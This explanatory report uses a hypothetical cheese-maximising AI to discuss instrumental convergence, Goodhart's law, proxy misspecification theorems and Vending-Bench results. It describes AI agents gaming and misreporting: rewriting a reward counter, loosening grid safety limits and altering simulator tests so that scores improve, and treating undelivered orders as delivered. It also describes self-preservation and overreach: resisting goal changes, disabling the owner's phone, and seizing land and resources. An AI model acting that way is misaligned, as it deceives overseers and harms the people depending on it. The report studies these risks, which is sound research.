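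*Prediction*, a forum post about a machine that makes squiggles instead of paperclips, argues that such a machine would put intelligence first. As long as it might still meet a rival, it would keep adding computing power, perhaps for millions or billions of years, before making any squiggles. A commenter replies that intelligence has limits, since no amount of it will beat a human chess master who starts far enough ahead. The cheese-year score also limits the delay, because the agent adds nothing to its total while it prepares. Another year of preparation is worthwhile only if it raises the expected total by more than about one part in ten billion, or somewhat more as the end approaches.

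### Waiting for a colder universe

Some physical arguments favour far longer waits. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations gather resources and then aestivate, which means lying dormant through a hot season. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 × 10¹² years it will approach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Energy saved until then could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation.

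The floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. Without it, waiting might always pay, as with the wine that keeps improving.

A civilisation maximising computations has a score like gross production, because each computation counts once, whenever it happens, but a cheese-year agent loses tonne-years throughout the wait. With a horizon of ten billion years, the agent couldn't use this plan, because the wait is 140 times longer than the horizon. If it counted until protons decay, which would take at least 10³⁴ years, the wait would be about one part in 10²² of the total, and even a tiny saving on freezers and repairs would justify waiting.

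The agent loses much more by waiting to gather matter. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that typical clusters of galaxies will be cut off from one another in about 120 billion years. After that, the agent could never reach matter outside its own cluster. They calculate that a civilisation spreading at close to the speed of light could bring home about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. Moving it would use up more than nine-tenths of the reachable mass, and they assume that even thin gas and dark matter can serve as fuel.

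Suppose, for illustration, that the agent loses a billionth of its reachable matter for every year it delays setting out. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about nine million years, instead of a hundred million. The agent can therefore be willing to wait a very long time to make cheese and still have reason to collect the matter for it quickly.

Reaching stars quickly matters less if the agent can turn mass directly into energy, because on Sandberg and colleagues' figures a star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass in its lifetime. If the agent can use only starlight, it loses usable energy whenever a star shines into empty space. A dormant civilisation would also leave machines on guard to stop newcomers from using up its resources, so the agent's dormancy would not make a town inside its territory safe.

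Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the reason for waiting is mistaken. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that it must go into the background radiation, where a lower temperature helps. But the universe is full of things that aren't yet in equilibrium, such as hot objects near cold ones. These can absorb entropy too, always losing one bit of order for each bit erased, so a civilisation can use them now without giving up anything later.

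The civilisation gets the bonus for waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. From then on, warm matter is useful only because the sky is colder. Spending the heat little by little as the sky cools yields almost no extra computation, but if the civilisation saves it until the sky reaches its final temperature, the yield is inversely proportional to that temperature. Bennett and colleagues say that the same reasoning applies to arranging matter into particular shapes, such as works of art the size of galaxies, if friction is the limiting factor. Under that condition, it would also apply to making cheese.

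Their correction removes the reason to lie dormant but gives a civilisation more reason to expand. Even inert matter could form the walls of a container that traps background radiation, giving the civilisation another place to put entropy. Both papers imply that an ambitious agent should begin by taking control of as much matter as it can.

### An agent that counts only tomorrow

Now suppose that the owner scores the agent only on the stock at noon tomorrow. The same four aims look very different.

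| Aim | Cheese-years over 10¹⁰ years | Stock at noon tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stay running | Worth great expense | Matters only until noon |
| Keep the goal | Resists any change that would cost cheese later | Resists changes before noon, ignores later ones |
| Gather matter | Wants everything within reach | Wants only what can become or bring in cheese by noon |
| Remove threats | Guards against anything that might ever harm the stock | Guards against losses before noon |

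Grace (2022) uses this difference in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to object to arguments that AI will take over the world. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She argues that drastic changes to the universe require long-term goals, and that people may have little economic reason to train AI systems to look more than a few years ahead.

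A discount rate and a cut-off at noon have different effects. Bostrom points out that an agent with a steady discount rate may still find it worthwhile to launch another probe a hundred million years from now, because the discount reduces the present value of both the resources the probe uses and what it brings back. The agent with the noon cut-off gives no value to anything the probe could bring back.

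An agent with a short horizon can still do local harm. Tonight the noon agent has a reason to lock out customers, empty a rival's warehouse and disable the phone that the owner would use to call an engineer. It also has less reason to be careful, because it ignores anything that happens after the count. An agent with ten billion years ahead of it has to consider lawsuits, angry neighbours and ruined pasture. If cheese arrives evenly over the day before the count, the noon agent would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to raise its chance of survival by one percentage point.

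### Would anyone build this agent?

An agent can maximise a utility function without trying to control everything, because, as the first section explained, a utility function can rank whole histories, including the agent's own actions. This undermines the last step of a common argument for expecting dangerous AI, which is that useful systems will avoid choices that others can exploit, so they will act as if they maximise a utility function, and so they will try to control everything. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any human and never tries to hack its opponent's computer. A trading agent could prefer profit only when it comes from legal trades. The more worrying kind of agent cares only about the state of the world and gives weight to all of it. It is informally called a "WorldSUM" agent, short for world-state utility maximiser.

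The dairy owner has good reasons to want a safer agent, one that cares only about running her dairy well and within the law. It would probably make as much cheese as she can sell and would be less likely to ruin her. But designers often find it easier to reward results than conduct, since profits appear daily while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Competition could also weaken the restrictions on the agent, and so could having AI systems design their successors. The objection therefore makes it less likely that anyone will build the cheese maximiser, or that ordinary training will produce one. It doesn't change what the cheese maximiser would do, because the worry is about goals like its own, a sum of the world's cheese over time.

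Grace also doubts that real systems will be maximisers. Exact maximisation takes too much computation for any physical machine. She describes systems that push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. They range from a thermostat to a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, funding research and building a vast mining empire. A house-cleaning robot could run on a huge list of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, and have no tendency to look for strange new ways to clean. If strong maximisers cause trouble, customers will have a reason to buy weaker ones.

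Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent is close to omniscient and that their theorems don't show which plans a limited system would find. But they argue that a powerful enough approximate maximiser would still be very likely to strip a region of resources if it could work out how. A limited cheese-maximising agent would therefore have the same motives as a nearly omniscient one, but fewer workable plans.

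Grace raises a separate doubt about whether intelligence brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average modern American can order drinks from across the ocean, because modern people share knowledge and work together. Building the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system with no money, rights or allies might be in a weak position, though she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. A cheese agent in a weak position would still benefit from the valley's water, but it might have no better option than to buy it.

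Philosophers have questioned the convergence thesis itself. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines: that certain things would help an agent reach its goal, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second claim needs further argument. Draining the river might add cheese, but the agent could leave it alone because a contract with the farmers would add more. Showing that an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan would drain the river requires comparing all the available plans, which is harder than showing that water is useful.

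In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would still tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, and to preserve its desires, as Bostrom expected. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite this work when they say that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. The question matters for predicting the behaviour of an AI system whose goals are unknown. We know the cheese agent's goal, so we can work out its reasons for seeking matter without knowing how common such reasons are.

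*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and criticises two existing accounts, including one based on probability. Raising the chance that a goal "is realised" is an odd way to describe the pursuit of more cheese, since no amount would complete it. But an agent with a numerical score doesn't need that idea, because it compares plans by expected tonne-years.

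According to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up cheese today won't want cheese tomorrow, so tomorrow it won't be failing at anything it then wants. A comment in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong describes a kind of agent that would still protect its values. It maximises

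E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

where V₀ is how it values states of the world now, sₜ is the state at time t, and E stands for the expected value. The agent applies today's values to every later moment, whatever it may want by then. Cheese-years have this form, so the agent counts the cheese it would lose through a change of goal before it allows the change. A designer who left out that feature could build an agent with less reason to resist.

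Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A state can seek power and still value foreigners' welfare somewhat. The cheese agent doesn't value anyone's welfare, but a designer might add a little concern for the village. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition on Δu shows why this might not be enough. If an intact village is worth a single bonus of a million points, one extra tonne of cheese kept for ten billion years is worth ten thousand times as much. If the village earns points every year, as the cheese does, its value also grows with the horizon. The agent would then compare the village's yearly points with the extra tonnes of cheese it could keep by taking the land.

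## Why more cheese stops meaning more of what people wanted

The dairy owner chose cheese as her measure because, in her experience, customers ate well in years when the dairy made plenty of it. An agent that maximises cheese looks for any way to make more, including in situations nothing like those years, where more cheese may not mean that customers eat well.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a problem of this kind in British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Most people know a broader version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this generalisation to Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist who wrote about audits of British universities. Neither version implies that anyone ends up worse off. The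 owner could stop learning anything about her customers from the tonnage while they went on eating as well as before. Whether maximising cheese does harm depends on how the link between tonnage and what customers want breaks.

Steven Kerr put the same idea as Goodhart's into the title of a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which the philosopher Sven Neth cites beside Goodhart's in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Campbell's law adds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's.

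Some of the best-known stories about targets are unreliable. In one, which may be apocryphal, a Soviet nail factory makes uselessly tiny nails when its target is the number of nails, and a few enormous ones when its target is weight. In another, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the British authorities in colonial India pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras to kill. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a plainer example, reporting that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code.

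### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose the agent gives each plan for the dairy a score based on its tonnage, and that

measured value = true value + error

If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean reflects true value. For example, if true values average 100 points, errors average zero, and both have a standard deviation of 10, a plan that scores 140 should deliver about 120. More generally, the share that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) writes this ratio as ρ², the square of the correlation between measure and goal.

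Searching more plans widens the gap between the winning plan's score and what it delivers. The best of ten such plans will score about 122 on average and deliver 111, while the best of a thousand will score about 146 and deliver 123, so the larger search still finds a better plan. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that, in this normal case, picking the highest score remains the best way to get a high true value. Noise of this kind makes the chosen plan deliver less than its score, on average, but it never makes more cheese worse than less.

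Noise is more dangerous when some estimates are much less accurate than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2. Five others each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. It could discount the less certain estimates, but only if it knows which ones they are.

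Extremal Goodhart occurs when the measure moves outside the range in which people observed the link. Let c be the tonnes of cheese made in a year, and suppose its true value is

c − c²/2000

The squared term stands for the harm done by making so much cheese, such as the loss of woodland and of milk that children would have drunk. At 100 tonnes the value is 95 points, so an owner whose records stop there would reasonably conclude that each tonne is worth about one point. The value peaks at 500 points when the dairy makes 1,000 tonnes, returns to zero at 2,000, and falls to −1,500 at 3,000. After reinvesting everything for 90 years, the agent makes about 8,100 tonnes a year, worth roughly −24,700 points.

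The owner's straight line fit well only because the squared term is small at low tonnages. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The relationship itself can also change past some threshold. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In the valley, the first 1,000 tonnes might use surplus milk, while every tonne after that uses milk somebody needed.

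Causal Goodhart occurs when the agent changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. In the owner's records, good pasture raised both the amount of cheese in the warehouse and the amount of food on her customers' tables. If the agent buys wheels from the dairy in the next valley, the cheese count rises but nobody new gets fed. This can happen even if the agent misunderstands nothing, because its own action breaks the link between the count and the food. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a teacher who changes the grades. They also describe cases where the action does some good at first. For example, wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

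Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. If the agent pays for cheese by weight, suppliers may pass off wax as cheese. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version, in which the supplier alters nothing and only chooses which wheels to offer. Some of his wheels are more profitable to him than others, and some weigh more because of extra wax. If he offers a batch in which the waxy wheels are also the most profitable, the agent will pick the most profitable wheels when it picks the heaviest.

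An agent that wants real cheese would lose out here, so it has a reason to cut the wheels open, unlike an agent that wants only a high count.

### What the objective leaves out

The owner's instruction also leaves out most of what she cares about. Suppose the valley has ten units of land, with x used for cheese and y for everything else, including vegetables, woods and houses. Let the true value be log x + log y (natural logarithms), so that each extra unit of land given to either use adds less than the last. The best division is five and five, with a value of about 3.22, but the agent is scored only on x.

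If one unit is in use for each purpose at the start and eight stand empty, the agent's expansion looks like this.

| Land for cheese | Land for everything else | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

While there is empty land, making more cheese makes the valley better off. Once the empty land runs out, the agent starts taking land from everything else. From then on, its score can rise by only another 11 per cent, but the true value falls without limit as y approaches zero.

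Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. The true utility depends on all the features and the proxy on only some of them. The proxy increases with every feature it includes, resources are limited, increasing any feature uses more resources, and all these relationships are continuous. The result holds if maximising the proxy settles on some final state.

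The proof starts from a state in which an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Reducing that feature slightly frees some resources without changing the proxy. The agent can spend them on a feature that the proxy includes, which raises the score, so the original state wasn't the best one for the proxy.

This argument assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources. A wood that keeps the pasture watered is an exception, because felling it would reduce the agent's milk supply. The agent would keep that wood unless it could water the grass with fewer resources.

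Driving a feature to its minimum might do little harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem, about true utility. It relies on a condition that Neth calls compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another for ever without either exceeding the budget or falling below any given level of true utility. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, some omitted feature would bring utility down to that level if its minimum were low enough. In the valley, the closer y can get to zero, the greater the loss.

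Neth objects that this shows only what would happen with a low enough minimum. In his example, the true utility is the sum of two features, x and y, which can't go below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, because the lower limit on y stops the agent from doing more harm. Neth adds that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even when things can get only so bad.

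He proposes replacing it with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy drives that feature to its minimum, so it must eventually leave things worse than they are now. The valley meets this condition because some land is used for everything else, and losing all of it would be a disaster. If a law reserved one unit of land for everything else, the condition would fail, since that land would already be at its minimum. The agent would then stop at nine units for cheese and one for everything else, with a true value of 2.20, and the valley would be better off than when it started.

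The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the original paper, but its meta-review, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), recorded doubts about how far the results apply to present-day systems and how transparent the conditions are. Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions by other routes. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a limited set of evaluation scores must under-invest in the kinds of quality those scores omit.

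### What counts as cheese

So far the agent has made cheese that the owner would recognise, but the highest-scoring thing that fits its definition of cheese may be something she never imagined. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this happens. A programmer thinks of several plans, notices that the one with the highest score is also good for people, and concludes that an agent with this score will do good. But the agent searches a larger set, which contains a plan she didn't think of that scores even higher and does much less good, or does harm. The lagoon in the boat-racing game was an unforeseen maximum.

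Yudkowsky's main example is a talk that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave in 2009. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should value improvements in how far it can compress the data from its senses, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random, so the AI can't compress them until it has the key, when it can compress them to almost nothing. The device could keep repeating this, and no scientific discovery would score nearly as well.

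The dairy's code might define cheese as set milk curd with at least a certain proportion of fat, while the owner had cheddar and brie in mind. The product that yields the most weight per litre of milk could be a barely set curd with as much water as the definition allows, which nobody would eat. If the owner bans watery curd, the next-best product will probably be something similar that the ban doesn't cover. A weak agent that knows only ordinary recipes would never reveal the problem, so years of good cheddar from such an agent are little evidence that the definition is sound.

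The definition looked right because a well-fed valley has more cheese than a starving one. But the well-fed valley has only a minute fraction of the cheese the agent could produce if it removed the valley's people. Arbital gives a similar example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. A world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than ours, but it might contain only about one for every 10³⁰ that the AI could make as tiny molecular faces, which involve no happiness.

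Even a more exact definition may not be enough. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, chose diamond as a goal because physics makes it unusually easy to define. The agent's utility is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, summed over all such atoms and the whole history of the universe. This is the cheese-year score with atoms in place of cheese. Yudkowsky considers it an open problem to specify a program that would pursue this goal, even with almost unlimited computing power.

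Much of the difficulty is that the definition refers to atoms and bonds, while the agent has to work out what the universe consists of. If its best theory of physics describes the world in other terms, something has to determine which patterns in that theory count as carbon. Yudkowsky uses the example to separate two problems that people often confuse. Human values are hard to specify because they are complicated, but even something as simple as diamond is hard to specify as a goal.

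The page also contains an accidental example. In a comment, a reader quotes the definition as requiring bonds to exactly *three* other carbon atoms and asks whether the number should be four. Graphite consists mainly of carbon with three such bonds, so an agent built from that wording would have filled its part of the universe with graphite.

### The cheese and the counter

The recorded amount of cheese can also differ from the actual amount. The owner tracks production by reading a counter connected to the warehouse scales. An agent that maximises cheese benefits from an accurate counter, because errors could lead it to make bad decisions, but for an agent that maximises the reading, the easiest approach may be to rewrite the counter's memory. A 64-bit counter can be set to show about 18 billion billion tonnes even if no cheese has been made.

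Both agents might fit the description "maximise total cheese", and they would behave alike until one could reach the counter. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, rewriting the counter is metric manipulation, the same causal failure as changing the grades. Researchers often call it wireheading when an agent interferes with its own reward signal.

The agent with the false counter may still be dangerous, depending on how its score adds up over time. If it needs a high reading only once, it has nothing more to do. If it sums the readings over all of time, it has to keep the counter running and stop anyone from correcting it. It therefore has the same reasons as the cheese-year agent to protect itself and gather energy, though it needs the dairy even less.

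### The geometry of a proxy that turns bad

In the valley, the true value rose while there was empty land and began to fall when the agent reached the limit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same picture explains when a proxy turns bad for a wide class of learning agents. They again use a Markov decision process, and for each policy they list how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

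Each list is a point in space, and together the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. A reward function is a direction in this space: the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. The true reward and the proxy are then two directions with an angle between them. At an angle of zero they rank all policies in the same order. (Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of the reward that no choice of policy can affect.)

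A learner that improves the proxy as fast as it can starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the learner hits a face of the polytope, it can't go any further that way, so it moves along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

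Rewards are linear in this setting, so let the true value in the valley example be x + 2y instead of using logarithms, with x + y at most 10. Starting from one unit of each, the agent increases the proxy, x, until it reaches (9, 1), which raises the true value from 3 to 11. It then moves along the boundary to (10, 0), which lowers the true value to 10. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 63 degrees.

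The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward, but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the learner is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, some reward within that range could be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which means that cos φ is less than sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's vector. The designer should therefore stop at the first step where

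gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of proxy

In the valley, the proxy's length is 1 and the sine of 63 degrees is about 0.89, so the rule stops the agent when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below about 0.89. The gain is 1 on the way to (9, 1) and about 0.71 along the boundary, so the agent stops at (9, 1), just before the true value would start to fall.

The rule is pessimistic, because it stops the agent as soon as any possible true reward would fall. If the true value had been x + y/2, continuing to (10, 0) would have raised it from 9.5 to 10. The rule also depends on the designer's estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than she thinks, the agent may do as much harm as it would with no rule.

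To find out how common the drop is, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but using it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

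So in about four cases out of five, pushing the proxy to its limit caused no such drop. That figure comes from random rewards in small worlds, and it may be quite different for a carefully chosen proxy or a far more capable agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of large AI models, where the proxy matches the goal at first and later stops doing so. Karwowski and colleagues also found that drops were less severe when they trained myopic agents, which is a bad sign for an agent that gives every future tonne full weight.

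### How much an objective has to specify

A drop in the true reward may be mild. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines, each based on a different kind of ignorance. The first, called the contemporary value, is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot with random settings in its control network falls over and lies on the floor, and the world stays much as it was.

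The other baseline, the primordial value, comes from a highly capable agent that knows the world well but maximises a goal unrelated to what people want. Even the best goal of this kind would lead the agent to rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. A catastrophe is a result below a chosen threshold that lies between the two baselines. An agent that causes a catastrophe has therefore done worse than a machine pressing buttons at random, and doing so takes great competence.

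Their theorem concerns objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. The designer fixes a proxy in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For the result to stay above the threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q)

Here I is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number p measures attainability. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. The number q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result behind it. D is a standard measure of how far apart V† and q are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability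 V† and one that lands heads with probability q.

A simplified case shows where 1/p comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes are randomly divided into a thousand groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent finds out, and picks the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. To guarantee safety, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in every group. Information about one group doesn't help the designer with the others, so she needs a thousand times as much as she would for one group.

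With a threshold of 0.5 and a q of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being within reach, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want, or half a gigabyte. A page of text defining cheese holds perhaps 25,000 bits.

Half a gigabyte is not an impossible amount, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. On their own analysis, however, D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome. Unless safe outcomes are extremely rare, that is far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough.

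The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned people dislike one flooded village would learn nothing about a second. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within known classes of outcome and not at all between them. The bound then depends on how attainable the classes are. They argue that this changes little, because if one outcome in a class is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. This may not hold for broad classes. A class such as "the valley carries on much as before" is within reach in almost any world, and if the agent could treat it as one class, 1/p would be close to 1.

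The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can bring about. This may be wrong too, since people's wants have developed around the kinds of life available to them. The theorem is best read as stating what would have to be true for almost any fixed objective to lead to disaster. Marklund and colleagues add that today's systems usually stop learning before people use them, and don't explicitly maximise an objective while in use. They also show that an agent with the right limits on its capability can do better than the contemporary value.

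In their hypothetical example, an electricity company has an AI agent maintain its grid software and scores the agent on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The code would now fail the simulator tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

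An older and less formal argument reaches a similar conclusion. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the claim that human value is fragile, meaning that if you slightly change an accurate description of it and optimise the world for the result, the world will be worthless by the original standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from a series on otherness and control, says that extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this. Two goals may agree in the situations we know, but a powerful agent searches far beyond them. If the agreement breaks down completely there, the best possible world for the slightly wrong goal is no better for us than a world picked at random.

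Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that the argument isn't specific to machines. If it holds, two people who both want as much happiness as possible, but have slightly different ideas of happiness, would each have to regard the other's ideal future as worthless. The same might be true of you before and after reading a moving book. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser if they had that much power. If so, some differences in values matter far less than the general argument suggests, and we need to know which.

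### The case for using proxies

The valley example gives part of the answer. Suppose the agent's objective includes both kinds of land but gives cheese twice its proper weight, so it maximises 2 log x + log y. It then uses about 6.7 units for cheese and 3.3 for everything else, and the true value is 3.10 instead of 3.22. Even a badly wrong weight loses very little of the value, but all of it is lost if the objective leaves out y altogether. Carlsmith reports a related point from Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value are rather specific kinds of small change, which remove boredom, contact with reality or consciousness entirely.

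This supports a common reply to Goodhart's law, which is that the designer should simply say what she wants. If a car dealer pays his staff for each car sold and they start selling at a loss, he forgot to include profit. On this view, the dairy owner is more to blame than the agent, because she cared about woods and vegetables but left them out of the objective. She should think hard about what could go wrong and add the variables involved.

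That advice would have saved the valley, but it works only if the list is complete. Suppose the land has a third use, as habitat for wild birds, and the true value is log x + log y + log z. Maximising an objective that includes cheese and everything people grow or build, but not the birds, still drives z to zero, and the true value again falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies however many features the objective includes, as long as at least one is missing.

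The owner also has to measure whatever she names. She can't put "good to eat" into the code, so she might use the scores from a panel of professional tasters. The agent will then make cheese for the panel, whose tastes differ a little from her customers'. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually repair a fault once somebody has found it, but they worry that there are too many possible faults to find them all in advance.

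People can rarely replace a proxy with the true objective, because nobody can write that down. Neth argues against maximising proxies, but he concedes that they have uses and suggests how to judge when one is worth having. The ideal proxy loss is the true utility at the real optimum minus the true utility of the outcome reached by maximising the proxy. If finding and pursuing the true objective would take more effort than this loss is worth, the proxy is the better choice. In the valley with one unit of land reserved by law, the loss is 3.22 − 2.20, or about one point, so the owner shouldn't put two points' worth of effort into a perfect objective. Without the reserve, the loss has no limit, and almost any effort would be worthwhile.

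He also defines an actual proxy loss, which compares the proxy's result with the present. With the reserve, the loss is negative because the valley gains 2.20 points, so a proxy can be far from ideal and still be much better than doing nothing.

Neth's results, like the theorem they build on, show where maximisation ends up but not how soon the harm begins. A person or a government may therefore stop before it does. A dairy that expands on to empty land for twenty years and then closes has only done good, even if expanding further might have done harm. Neth thinks it would be foolish to count on being dead before a proxy fails, and he expects the problem to be worse for AI systems, which apply more optimisation and may operate on a much larger scale. The cheese maximiser is the extreme case, since it has no reason to stop when the empty land runs out.

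## What tests of AI agents show

This report has so far assumed that the dairy's agent pursues cheese. Researchers who study a real system have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several explanations. An agent may make a lot of cheese because the owner told it to. It may have learned in training to do whatever raised its reward, such as the reading on the warehouse scales. Or it may have a goal of its own, which it would keep even where nobody asks for cheese and no reward depends on it.

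The owner could tell these possibilities apart by changing the situation. If she tells the agent to make butter instead, an obedient agent makes butter. If somebody leaves a stone on the scales, an agent that pursues the reading has no reason to remove it. If she sends the agent to run a bakery, without mentioning cheese or installing scales, only an agent with its own goal of making cheese looks for large supplies of milk.

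Most tests of long tasks tell the agent its target and measure how well it does, so they mainly measure obedience. Training experiments give better evidence about whether agents pursue reward. It is much harder to get evidence that a system holds the same goal across settings.

### A year with a vending machine

The closest real test to the dairy owner's instruction is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Language models write the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, weather and day of the week.

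The score was net worth at the end of the run, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but sold nothing in its worst run. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who had five hours and no earlier knowledge of the task, reached $844.

These agents did not maximise relentlessly. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, although an agent that cared only about money would have had good reason to keep trading. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's working memory filled up.

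In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying products and piled them up in storage. The scoring rule did not penalise this, because it counted unsold products at what they cost, so buying $100 of drinks left net worth unchanged. Backlund and Petersson saw signs of mismanagement, since the model ordered new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

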